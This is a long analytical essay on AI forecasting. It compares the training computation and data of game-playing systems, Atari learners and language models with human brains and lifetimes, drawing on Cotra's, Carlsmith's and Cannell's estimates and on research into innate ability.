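Researchers measure a Go program's training in games rather than years. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying any human games, played itself 4.9 million times in three days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. Its predecessor had played 30 million games. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional can play about five games a day. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's games would take 2,700 years.

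### The same training counted in FLOP

Suppose a professional practises for 10,000 hours. On Cotra's central estimate, the player's brain performs this much computation in that time:

10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s = 3.6e22 FLOP

AlphaStar's training took about 1e23 FLOP, roughly three times as much as the human player's training. But the player also relied on what they had learned earlier in life. Including the first 20 years of life brings the player's total to about 6e23 FLOP, about six times as much as AlphaStar used.

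The 1e23 figure is approximate. The Register (2019) reported that DeepMind used 384 of Google's TPU v3 accelerators for the 44 days. Google rated each at about 4.2e14 FLOP/s, so at a third of that speed they would have performed 2e23 FLOP.

Berner and colleagues give OpenAI Five's training compute as 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 1e15 FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.6e19 FLOP, so the total is 6.7e22 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero ran about 1,600 simulations through its network before each move, at about 1.7e10 FLOP each. By a rough estimate, its 4.9 million games, at 150 moves each, took about 2e22 FLOP.

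| System | Practice, compared with 10,000 hours | Training FLOP | Compared with 10,000 hours of a brain | Compared with 20 years of a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 1,000 times | 2e22 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| AlphaStar, all twelve agents | 12,000–23,000 times | 1e23 | 3 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI Five | 39,000 times | 6.7e22 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| Rerun | 7,000 times | 1.3e22 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

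The practice figure for AlphaGo Zero assumes that five games fill a ten-hour day. The one for Rerun uses the estimate of 8,400 years.

OpenAI Five practised 39,000 times as long as the professional but used less than twice the computation, because it did so little with each second of play. Dividing its training compute by its 45,000 years gives about 5e10 FLOP per second, including the computation spent on learning. A brain performs about 21,000 times as much. The two differences nearly cancel:

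39,000 / 21,000 = 1.9

Its network had only 159 million parameters, while a human brain has at least 1e14 synapses.

A Dota professional may train for more than 10,000 hours. *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches* quotes Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, using a figure of 12,000 to 20,000 hours. A brain would use 4e22 to 7e22 FLOP in that time, about as much as OpenAI Five's whole training. OpenAI Five also beat a team of five people, whose brains together would have used five times as much as one player's.

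*SCC* describes a later StarCraft program that beat grandmasters in test matches and a top professional at a live event, after training with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. If AlphaStar used 1e23 FLOP, this program used about 1e22, less than a third of the computation a brain performs in 10,000 hours of practice.

Developers chose small networks and enormous amounts of play because simulated games are easy to generate in large numbers. Berner and colleagues found that training on each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the system from learning to play competently. OpenAI Five therefore used each piece of data about once. A person can play only one match at a time, so they have much more reason to learn all they can from each one.

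It is also risky to apply these ratios to a transformative model. Total computation stayed close to the human level in these games because the networks were small, and a brain-sized network trained in the same way would lose that advantage. Cotra's central estimate is that a transformative model would have 3e14 parameters, about 2 million times as many as OpenAI Five had. Under her rule for how data requirements grow with size, it would need about 100,000 times as many data points.

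### Learning Atari games in two hours

Other researchers have made saving experience the goal. Their usual test, Atari 100k, allows a system 100,000 moves in each of 26 Atari video games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) converts this to 1.85 hours of play. The test compares the system with a person:

score = (system's points − random player's points) / (person's points − random player's points)

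A score of 1 means human level. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the human standard as a person given two hours of play, so the person and the system have nearly equal practice. This standard is modest, and systems that far exceed it with unlimited practice still fall well short of human world records.

In 2021, Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero became the first system to beat the human standard on this budget, with a mean score of 1.94 and a median of 1.09. DQN, an earlier system, needed 500 times as much play to do about as well. EfficientZero learns to predict what the game will do next, then plans by searching through imagined moves. Its predecessor learned mainly from points and final results, which are single numbers. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next frame with the actual frame, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.

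A mean score hides large differences between games. The method introduced in *NASDAQ* (2026) averaged 75 points in Boxing and 158 in Amidar after the same two hours. That is about six times the human score in Boxing but only 9% of the human score in Amidar, based on the human scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). Many researchers therefore report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results.

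EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor, still had the best results in mid-2025. Improving the score without more play can take a lot of computation. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five copies of BBF, a 2023 system with 39 million parameters, side by side. They averaged the copies' estimates of how good each move was, which cancels out some of the errors that come from having little data.

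| System | Interquartile mean | Computation, relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|
| BBF | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF enlarged about fivefold | 0.72 | 14 |
| Five averaged copies of BBF | 0.96 | 8.1 |

The five copies take more than five times as much computation because each one uses the outputs of all the others, so a training step takes 25 evaluations instead of BBF's one. The enlarged network did worse than the original, probably because it fitted its small amount of data too closely. None of these scores is a record, since Feigenbaum and colleagues ran everything at a setting that uses less computation than BBF's best.

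That setting controls how many times the system updates its parameters for each move it plays. DQN made one update every four moves. Feigenbaum and colleagues made two per move, and BBF works best with eight, which is 32 times DQN's rate. A developer can therefore reduce the experience a system needs by using more computation, so the amount of practice a machine needs is partly a choice. But a large increase in computation can bring only a small gain. Here, eight times the computation raised the score by only 14%.

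### What has to be counted

These ratios mean little until one decides what to count as training for each side. Including the player's earlier life raises the human total by a factor of about 18. Leaving it out understates the human's training, because someone who picks up an Atari controller for the first time already knows that balls bounce and that enemies should be avoided. But counting all of the player's first 20 years overstates it, because the player also spent them learning to talk, read and cook.

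AlphaStar had inherited knowledge too, because it began by imitating 971,000 recorded games between people. This alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. In a simplified experiment, an agent trained without any human data was worse than the game's "very easy" computer opponent. At about ten minutes a game, the people in those recordings played for about 320,000 hours in total. Their brains performed about 1.2e24 FLOP in that time, twelve times the computation in AlphaStar's training. A forecaster who counts a human player's childhood as training should arguably count some of this computation as part of AlphaStar's. The problem doesn't arise for AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

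The comparison also depends on how much of the brain is included. If only a tenth of it works on the game, 10,000 hours of practice take 3.6e21 FLOP, and AlphaStar used 28 times as much. The shares that Carlsmith and Shor assumed for vision were guesses, and a guess for StarCraft would be worse because the game involves sight, planning, memory and fast hand movements. The uncertainty about the brain's total computation matters even more. Under Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, AlphaStar used anywhere from 280 times as much computation as the whole brain does in 10,000 hours to about a thirtieth as much.

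Published totals for game-playing systems omit much of the computing used in training. OpenAI's 770 petaflop/s-days cover only the chips that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Roughly another 30% went on chips that chose the moves during practice games, and 30% on processors that ran the games. Berner and colleagues also left out small trial runs and false starts. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* excludes tuning and evaluation from its $3.2 million estimate for repeating AlphaStar's training.

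Rerun used a fifth of OpenAI Five's computation and won over 98% of its games against it, but only because OpenAI had spent ten months finding the right design. Rerun's total is the better guide to how efficiently a finished method learns, although developing a method for the first time takes an amount of computation closer to OpenAI Five's. The human equivalent of that design work is evolution, which a comparison with one player's practice leaves out.

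### Why games may flatter machines

The systems did not do everything a professional does. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota's 117 characters, and it bought items according to fixed rules its developers had written. It received the state of the game as about 16,000 numbers, so it did not have to learn to read the screen. OpenAI tried training with 25 characters, but the system was not learning them fast enough to reach professional level before the championship match. Members of the public won 42 of 7,257 games against the final version. AlphaStar was also not very robust against unfamiliar tactics, according to The Register, though it played the full game with a restricted camera view and limits on its speed.

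Games also give a learner clear feedback. OpenAI Five earned rewards for gathering resources and killing enemies as well as for winning, so it got feedback before the end of a 45-minute match. OpenAI's developers considered these extra rewards important to its success. In Cotra's terms, the extra rewards shortened the effective horizon, which would be much harder to do for a research project.

The largest advantage these systems have over human players is probably the simulator. A StarCraft program can play 16,000 matches at once, and losing them does no harm. AlphaGo Zero also used the exact rules of Go to try out moves in its search, and its count of 4.9 million games excludes those positions. OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience can be impractical to collect outside a simulation, though it also trained a system entirely in simulation to turn a block with a robotic hand, and the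 system then worked on a real hand. Without a good simulator, a developer cannot use tens of thousands of years of practice to make up for a small, inefficient learner, so the system has to learn more from each attempt. That may take a larger network or more computation per attempt.

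## Language models compared with a human lifetime of learning

Cotra's lifetime hypothesis describes a single learner that acquires the abilities of an educated adult. Game-playing systems each learned one narrow skill. Language models do a much wider range of work, so they come closer to that description than any other system.

### GPT-3's hundred lifetimes of text

Cotra assumed that a person reads about three tokens a second, or 3 billion in 32 years, which makes GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens equal to 100 lifetimes. This assumes reading day and night, but other ways of counting give similar results. Jacob Cannell put the words a person hears, reads and thinks by the age of 30 at about 6 billion tokens, and also gave a lower figure of 1 billion for the words an adult takes in. These figures would make GPT-3's training equal to 50 or 300 lifetimes.

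In computation, GPT-3 used less than one lifetime. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to process it and four to work out how to change the parameters afterwards:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 = 3.2e23

GPT-3's training took about a third of the 1e24 FLOP that Cotra assigned to a human lifetime. GPT-3 could process so much text with so little computation because it was small. If three tokens count as one subjective second, its training took 3.2e12 FLOP per subjective second, about 320 times less than the brain's 1e15. It had 100 times the experience of a human lifetime, so its total computation was 100/320, or about 0.3, of the human figure.

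A model with 3e14 parameters, Cotra's central estimate, would lose this advantage. It would have about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and, under her rule, need almost 400 times as many tokens. Training it would take about 2e29 FLOP, or 200,000 human lifetimes of computation. GPT-3's total is therefore weak evidence of what a brain-sized network would need, and better evidence of how much a small network can learn.

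### Training totals since 2020

Developers have since increased both model size and training data. The table shows each model's total training computation divided by the computation a brain performs in 32 years. The training estimates are from Epoch AI for every model except GPT-3. The last two columns use the two ends of Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation.

| Model | Training FLOP | Lifetimes, brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | At 1e13 | At 1e17 |
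|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2e23 | 0.3 | 32 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 21 | 2,100 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8e25 | 38 | 3,800 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | 64 | 6,400 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | 150 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 460 | 46,000 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 500 | 50,000 | 5 |

Epoch AI inferred some of these compute totals from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It calls the figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

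Meta's Llama 3.1-405B shows how far developers have gone in favour of data. Its 405 billion parameters and total training computation imply about 16 trillion tokens of training data, or 5,200 lifetimes of reading. The computation was equal to only 38 lifetimes.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run by computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI's algorithms were worse than its rivals'. If so, the multiplier depends on the developer as well as the year.

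### Which multipliers fit what the models can do

Leading models now do a good deal of professional work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems.

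Neither model appears in Epoch AI's figures, so any multiplier for them needs a guess about their training. Suppose one of them took ten times as much computation as Grok 4, or 5e27 FLOP. Suppose also that its developer used 20 tokens for each parameter, the proportion that DeepMind chose for its language model Chinchilla. Then the number of parameters, N, follows from the training formula:

6 × N × 20N = 5e27, so N = 6.5e12

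2 × 6.5e12 × 3 tokens per second = 3.9e13 FLOP per subjective second

A model of this size would use about a twenty-fifth as much computation as the brain, so its multiplier would be 0.04. If the brain's computation is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the multiplier would be about 4. The real multiplier could well be lower, because developers often train smaller models on more data. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, was trained on nearly 40 tokens per parameter.

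On this evidence, Cotra's factor of 10 looks too high for projects that a model completes as well as a professional. However, models often write long passages of reasoning before they answer. If a model processes 25 tokens for each token a person would read or write on the same project, it uses as much computation as the brain. At 250 tokens, it uses 10 times as much, which matches Cotra's factor.

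The multiplier for training is much higher, at 500 lifetimes for Grok 4 and 5,000 for the hypothetical model. But one model can do parts of many jobs, while each person learns one or two. The tasks in GDPval come from 44 occupations, and 44 people would need 44 lifetimes to learn them. Dividing by 44 reduces the multipliers to 11 and 114. This makes the model look somewhat more efficient than it is, because all 44 people had to learn to talk and read, which a model has to learn only once. A developer who wanted a model for a single job would also probably have to pay for most of the same training.

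Low multipliers for a fully transformative model now look unlikely. Training Grok 4 used 500 lifetimes of computation, and economic growth did not rise tenfold. Cotra's wide distribution for the lifetime multiplier had a median of 1,000 and put nearly half its probability below 500. Her median also assumed the methods of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Astral Codex Ten reports, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 120,000 lifetimes of computation with those methods. The lack of an economic transformation is only partial evidence that the models can't cause one, since companies also take time to adopt new technology. Also, if the brain performs 1e17 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training used only five lifetimes of computation.

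Very high multipliers look unlikely for the kinds of professional work that models already do. Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis has a median of 1e38 FLOP, more than ten orders of magnitude above the hypothetical model. If work that takes a person hours or days required close to that much training, Fable 5.2 should have failed nearly all the freelance projects. But the projects it still fails could be much harder to learn.

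Machine abilities are too uneven for a single multiplier to describe. GPT-6 Astra solves mathematics problems that most mathematicians cannot, yet it failed most of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* adds that no AI system can stalk an antelope or spin a web. For skills that machines have not matched, the computation they use now gives only a lower limit on the multiplier.

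### Training on as many words as a child hears

Children learn to speak from far fewer words than any of these models. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have trained language models on about as many words as a child might encounter. One track allows 10 million words and another allows 100 million. GPT-3 trained on more than 2,000 times as many words as the larger track allows.

The usual test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared winning entries and related studies, and found that models trained on child-sized data generally score below people. Making the text more like what children hear had mixed effects. Presenting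 simple sentences before complex ones, as parents tend to, did not reliably help either.

Even these results flatter the models in several ways:

- Most of the models went through their text between 3 and 10 times, and a child hears each sentence once. With ten passes, 100 million words become a billion words of practice. The organisers at first set no limit, on the grounds that people can go on learning from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for this. The third and fourth rounds allow at most ten passes.
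- Much of the text is unlike anything a young child hears. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first round's text was developmentally plausible. The winner of the second round used its own mixture, with about 10% speech directed at children.
- Many of the best models learn by filling in missing words, using the words on both sides of the gap. A child has to follow a sentence from beginning to end.

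The test may favour the models too. People can judge a sentence without seeing a nearly identical one beside it, and some linguists argue that a model's probabilities depend mostly on a sentence's meaning rather than its grammar. But children get help that the models lack, because parents gesture and look at the things they are talking about.

The fourth round, held in 2026, kept the limits of 10 million and 100 million words and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). A separate contest, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), covers only Chinese.

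These experiments match the child's data but come nowhere near the child's computation. Suppose a model has 100 million parameters and practises on a billion words, counted as one token each:

6 × 1e8 × 1e9 = 6e17 FLOP

On Cotra's central estimate, a brain does that much computation in ten minutes. In its first five years, a child's brain does about 260,000 times as much. So a child might learn from fewer words partly by doing more computation on each one. A developer cannot copy this just by enlarging the network, because a large network tends to fit a small body of text too closely and then does badly on new sentences.

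The BabyLM results suggest that 100 million words are enough for a network to learn much of English grammar. If so, most of GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of text went towards other things, such as facts, styles and specialised subjects that no single person masters. The ratio of 100 therefore overstates how much more data a machine needs to learn what one person knows.

### Learning inside the context window

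A trained model can also learn from its context window, the text it can take into account at once, without any change to its parameters. If that text contains the manual for an unfamiliar program, the model can often start using the program straight away. Shor suspected that a bee's learning is more like this than like training, and the same argument applies to people. On this view, learning in context corresponds to learning over a human lifetime, and pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, corresponds to evolution.

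The comparison has some biological support. The Transmitter describes how the genome carries instructions for neural circuits that let animals perform complex tasks without vast amounts of experience. Part of an artificial network's training has to replace that inheritance.

The choice changes the ratio greatly. The last row of the table assumes that the hypothetical model of 6.5e12 parameters reads a million tokens, which would take a person nearly four days without a break. That row leaves out the extra computation a model needs to relate each token to earlier ones.

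| Comparison | Machine, FLOP | Biology, FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training and one lifetime | 5e26 | 1e24 | 500 |
| Grok 4's training and evolution | 5e26 | 1e41 | 5e-15 |
| Reading a million tokens in context and a person reading them | 1.3e19 | 3.3e20 | 0.04 |

Pretraining covers some of what evolution did for people and some of what a person learns at school. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1-405B takes up about 1,000 times as much space as the human genome's 7.5e8 bytes. Much of that space presumably stores things nobody knows at birth, such as the dates of battles and the rules of programming languages. This weakens the analogy between pretraining and evolution, which would imply that machine learning is far more efficient than evolution and that a trained model learns new material with less computation than a person.

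Learning in context is also a limited substitute for a lifetime of learning. A person can build on what they learned years ago, but a model loses what it learned from a text once that text leaves its context window, unless it keeps notes or its developer trains it further.

For Cotra, the important question was how much training it takes to produce a good learner. She described three possibilities:

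- Predicting text, which gives feedback at every word, could teach concepts that carry over to almost everything else. The effective horizon would then be short.
- Perhaps 1% or 10% of the training data would have to consist of long tasks, such as learning a complex skill over subjective months. Those tasks would then account for most of the cost.
- Skills learned over short periods could carry over only partly to longer ones, so that each longer timescale needs a smaller share of the data. If 80% of the data can come from the shortest timescale, 80% of the remainder from the next, and so on, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20%, it is 4.4 years.

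In 2020 no model could learn a complex new game within minutes, and she counted this against low estimates. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games that a player has to work out without instructions. This favours the shorter horizons, although the games are much shorter than a research project. OpenAI credits the model's abilities to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so predicting text alone may not have been enough.

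### Cannell's model of capability

In 2022 Cannell proposed that one quantity explains most of the differences in capability among both brains and artificial networks:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations in each cycle of learning, and T is the number of cycles. For an artificial network, P is its training compute. For a brain, Cannell multiplied the number of synapses by a maximum rate of about 100 operations a second, then by the number of seconds the animal takes to mature. A honeybee has about 1e9 synapses and matures in about 1e6 seconds, so its P is about 1e17.

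He applied this to eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks. The table shows most of them in order.

| System | P | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 1e11 | Live as a roundworm |
| DQN | 4e15 | Play Atari games |
| Honeybee | 1e17 | Fly, navigate and forage |
| AlexNet | 5e17 | Classify photographs |
| Lizard | 1e19 | Live as a lizard |
| AlphaGo | 5e20 | Play Go at professional level |
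| CLIP, a large vision network | 1e21 | Many visual tasks |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 1e21 | Primate vision |
| Cat | 2e21 | Ambush, play and explore |
| Raven | 2e22 | Use tools and plan |
| VPT | 5e22 | Play Minecraft well enough to make diamond tools |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | Many language tasks |
| Chinchilla | 6e23 | Many language tasks |
| Language areas of the human brain | 1e24 | Human language |
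| Whole human brain | 1e25 | General intelligence |

Cannell concluded that capability rises with P for brains and machines alike, which amounts to a lifetime multiplier of about 1. He gave a 75% chance of human-level general AI by 2032. His evidence included studies in which language models and the brain's language areas developed similar internal representations. He also argued that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger and trained for longer, so developers should not expect to need a special human design.

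He put the computation in a human lifetime at 1e25 FLOP, compared with Cotra's 1e24. He estimated that a human brain performs about 1e14 operations a second, but that an artificial network would need about 1e16 FLOP/s to do the same work, because it cannot skip inactive connections as the brain does. His estimate for the brain therefore already includes some of the machine's inefficiency. Reaching his lifetime total from Cotra's would take a multiplier of 10.

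The ranking depends heavily on judgement, because there is no common test for a cat and a program that plays Minecraft. Cannell first wrote that VPT played as well as expert humans. Rohin Shah called this wildly false, and Cannell changed the description to say that VPT could make diamond tools. Shah still placed VPT well below a cat. He pointed out that simulated worlds are much less varied than the real one, and suspected that VPT had memorised common human strategies rather than learned to plan. Another reader noted that a patient trainer can teach a cat to obey commands and perform tricks, which VPT could not learn to do.

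Cannell replied that a cat connected to Minecraft would probably never make a diamond tool, while VPT's training method might work well in a simulated cat's life. He agreed that a cat's brain is more general and uses its computation better. This weakens the model, since P was supposed to capture most of what matters.

Some animals fit only with additional explanations. The long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person. Cannell answered that the whale matures faster and has less to learn from in the open ocean, while people can use language to learn from earlier generations. These explanations are reasonable, but they imply that the quality of the training data matters as well as P.

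Later models can be used to test Cannell's figure for humans. GPT-4 passed 1e25 FLOP in 2023 and Grok 4 used 50 times that amount, but neither could do everything an educated person can. Cannell had allowed for this by treating P as a limit on capability and saying that new algorithms might also be necessary. A model with a high P that falls short of human ability therefore does not refute him, and the only clear counterexample would be a human-level model with a much smaller P. He did better on language, where he expected machines to reach human level around 2024, give or take three years.

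Cannell also disputed the common view that machines need more data than people. He estimated that the eyes send the brain about 1e7 bits a second, or 1e16 bits by the age of 30. He put GPT-3's training text at 5e12 bits, one two-thousandth as much. The Transmitter, by contrast, says GPT-4's dozens of terabytes of text are many orders of magnitude more than a toddler needs to learn to speak. By Cannell's method, a three-year-old has already received over 100 terabytes through the eyes. Most of those bits carry little information about language, and children born blind also learn to talk, so word counts are the fairer comparison for grammar. But years of looking also give a child a large body of visual data about how objects move and how people behave, which GPT-3 did not have.

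## Arguments about which should be the more efficient learner

Comparisons of machines with bees, game players and children don't separate the effect of a learner's method from the effects of its size, inborn structure and experience. Researchers have therefore also argued from theory about whether a brain or a machine should learn more from each example and each FLOP.

### How backpropagation works and what it costs

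When a network makes a mistake, the training program has to decide which of its parameters to change, and by how much. Nearly all current systems do this with backpropagation. The network processes an example, and the program measures the error in its output. The program then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each unit contributed to the error. Each connection changes according to a simple product:

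change in connection = −(learning rate) × (sending unit's activity) × (receiving unit's error signal)

The error signal is the hard part because, for a unit in the middle of the network, it depends on the error signals of all the units it feeds and on the strengths of the connections to them. Those error signals depend in turn on the units after them, up to the output.

This backward pass is why learning from an example takes about three times as much computation as just processing it. The pass calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error on that example.

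A synapse has much less information available. It can respond to the activity of the two neurons it connects and to chemicals around it, but spikes normally travel one way along a nerve fibre, and nobody has found a pathway that brings each neuron its own precise error signal. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* treats how the brain could implement backpropagation as an open question. The review also gives a reason to think the brain does something similar, which is that networks trained to classify images or navigate develop units that resemble neurons in the brain areas that do those jobs. For early vision this evidence is weak, because untrained networks match area V1 even better than trained ones.

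### Learning rules the brain might use

Carlsmith asked experts how much computation various proposed learning rules would take. The costs in the table are his, and he considers them rough.

| Rule | Cost | Implication if the brain uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian: a synapse changes according to the activity of the neurons on both sides, sometimes with a reward signal | 3–5 FLOP per synaptic update | Learning is cheap, but machines get better-directed changes |
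| Benna and Fusi's model: each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds | 2–30 times a model with one number per synapse | The brain uses extra computation to learn new things without losing old ones |
| First-order gradient descent, the family that includes standard training | About 2 times a network that does not learn | The rule gives neither side a large advantage |
| Second-order gradient descent, which also uses the curvature of the error | Grows steeply with network size | The brain may need fewer examples, at a very high cost in computation |
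| Node perturbation: make random changes and keep those that bring reward | Less than 2 times a network that does not learn | Machines have a much better rule |

Three of the experts, Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards, favoured an estimate close to the compute that first-order gradient descent needs. Anthony Zador expected the Hebbian account to be broadly right, and Chris Eliasmith uses a version of it in his brain simulations. Paul Christiano thought it very implausible that the brain uses a second-order method, and Carlsmith found nobody who argued that it does.

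A learning rule can need little computation per step and still learn inefficiently, as node perturbation shows. Each trial produces one number, the change in reward, which reflects the random changes to all the units together. Separating out each unit's contribution takes very roughly as many trials as there are units, whereas backpropagation gets the same information from a single backward pass. A brain has about 1e11 neurons, and one trial per second for 32 years would give about 1e9 trials, only a hundredth of the number needed for one good estimate of which way to change every unit. Richards similarly rejected the rule because people learn from less data than it would require.

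A Hebbian rule would fit easily within Carlsmith's compute budget for the brain. If every spike that reaches a synapse triggers an update, learning takes 3e13 to 5e15 FLOP/s, based on his counts of synapses and spikes. He also cites an estimate that ordinary signalling uses more than half the energy of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. If energy use is roughly proportional to computation, which he doubts is always true, including learning would less than double the total computation.

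Apart from the second-order methods, no learning rule on Carlsmith's list takes more than about 30 times as much computation as running the network. The computation a rule requires therefore cannot explain why a language model is trained on thousands of lifetimes of text. The explanation has to involve how well directed the changes to the network are, the structure the learner starts with, or what it has to learn. The list may also omit the rule the brain uses. Carlsmith notes that the brain learns in ways nobody can reproduce, and Kording suggested that the brain might adjust ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane, as well as synapses.

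### Hinton's suggestion that backpropagation is better

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, spent much of his career looking for ways the brain could do something similar. In 2023 he suggested that backpropagation might be better than the brain's own method of learning. Large language models had up to about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a brain, yet they stored far more facts than any one person knew. Backpropagation therefore seemed to store more knowledge in each connection.

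The best reply is that the model also had far more to learn from. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, which at human reading speed is about 13 seconds of experience for each parameter. A brain has at least 1e14 synapses and gets 1e9 seconds of experience by the age of 32, or at least 100,000 synapses for each second. The model has to fit a huge amount of experience into a small network, while the brain has to learn as much as possible from limited experience with connections to spare, so a learning rule that works well for one may work badly for the other.

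Results from language models trained on about as much language as a child receives suggest that backpropagation does not learn better than the brain when data is scarce, though a child also has the advantages of a much larger network and an inherited starting point.

Hinton's side has the better evidence on the compute efficiency of large models. Developers spend enormous sums on training and would save a great deal by switching to a brain-like learning rule that needed fewer FLOP, yet leading models still learn by gradient descent. This evidence is not decisive, because today's chips and software suit backpropagation, and a better rule might still be undiscovered.

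### What animals inherit

The most developed argument that brains should be the more efficient learners is that they do not start from nothing. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. He mentions a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, to get that many in a year. Many AI researchers concluded that children must have a powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience, but Zador thinks even that would be too slow for most animals. A squirrel can jump between trees within months of birth, a colt can walk within hours, and a spider can hunt from the start.

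His best example is burrowing. Closely related species of deer mice dig tunnels of different lengths and shapes. When a mother of one species raises pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents, so they cannot have learned the design from her.

Natural selection favours inborn abilities because learning takes time, and an inexperienced animal may die before it has learned enough. But inborn behaviour works less well when the environment changes quickly. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Zador describes inheritance and learning as working together. Young rats start forming a mental map the first time they leave the nest, but the map's contents depend on where they go.

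People are the hardest case for Zador's argument. He acknowledges that we may spend more time learning than any other animal, and the skills that matter most for transformative AI, such as programming and running a company, are too recent for evolution to have supplied directly, though it could have supplied their foundations. Zador thinks mouse-level intelligence might be most of the way to human intelligence, because the human brain seems to use no fundamentally new principles.

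### The genomic bottleneck

Whatever an animal inherits has to fit in its genome. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compare the size of the genome with the information needed to list every connection:

| | Genome, bits | Connections, bits |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons | 2e8 | 9e4 |
| Human cortex | about 1e9 | at least 1e15 |

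The worm's genome could hold its wiring diagram many times over. The human genome is five or six orders of magnitude too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing a brain. Zador, who also worked on the 2024 study, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

The bottleneck can support either side. It limits how much specific knowledge evolution can pass on, which suggests that people learn most of what they know during life. But it may also filter out all but the most general and useful patterns, which would make a good starting point for learning.

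Shuvaev and colleagues tested the second idea with a pair of networks. The larger one performs a task. The smaller one plays the part of the genome. It receives labels for two units in the larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Training alternates between the two:

1. The larger network trains on the task for a short time.
2. The smaller network learns to reproduce the resulting connections as well as it can.
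3. The smaller network generates a new version of the larger one, and the cycle starts again.

For handwritten digits, the researchers repeated this 500 times. They then measured how well a newly generated network did before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy of an ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
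| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections would score 10% on either task. In a simple video game, performance at birth stayed nearly perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression, so a very small genome can encode a network that works immediately.

However, the inherited networks did not learn faster. On the photographs, they started at a higher level and then improved along the same curve as a network that had reached that level by ordinary training. They sometimes did worse on a new task. For example, a network that inherited connections trained on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections.

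Some gains appeared when the old and new tasks had more in common. A network trained on photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20, and a version compressed 92-fold did just as well. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version needed 3.2 passes to reach 50% accuracy and the uncompressed one needed 4.8. In another experiment, networks had to make a simulated cheetah run forward. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding along on its back, while the compressed networks made it run normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted faster because they didn't have to unlearn an odd way of moving.

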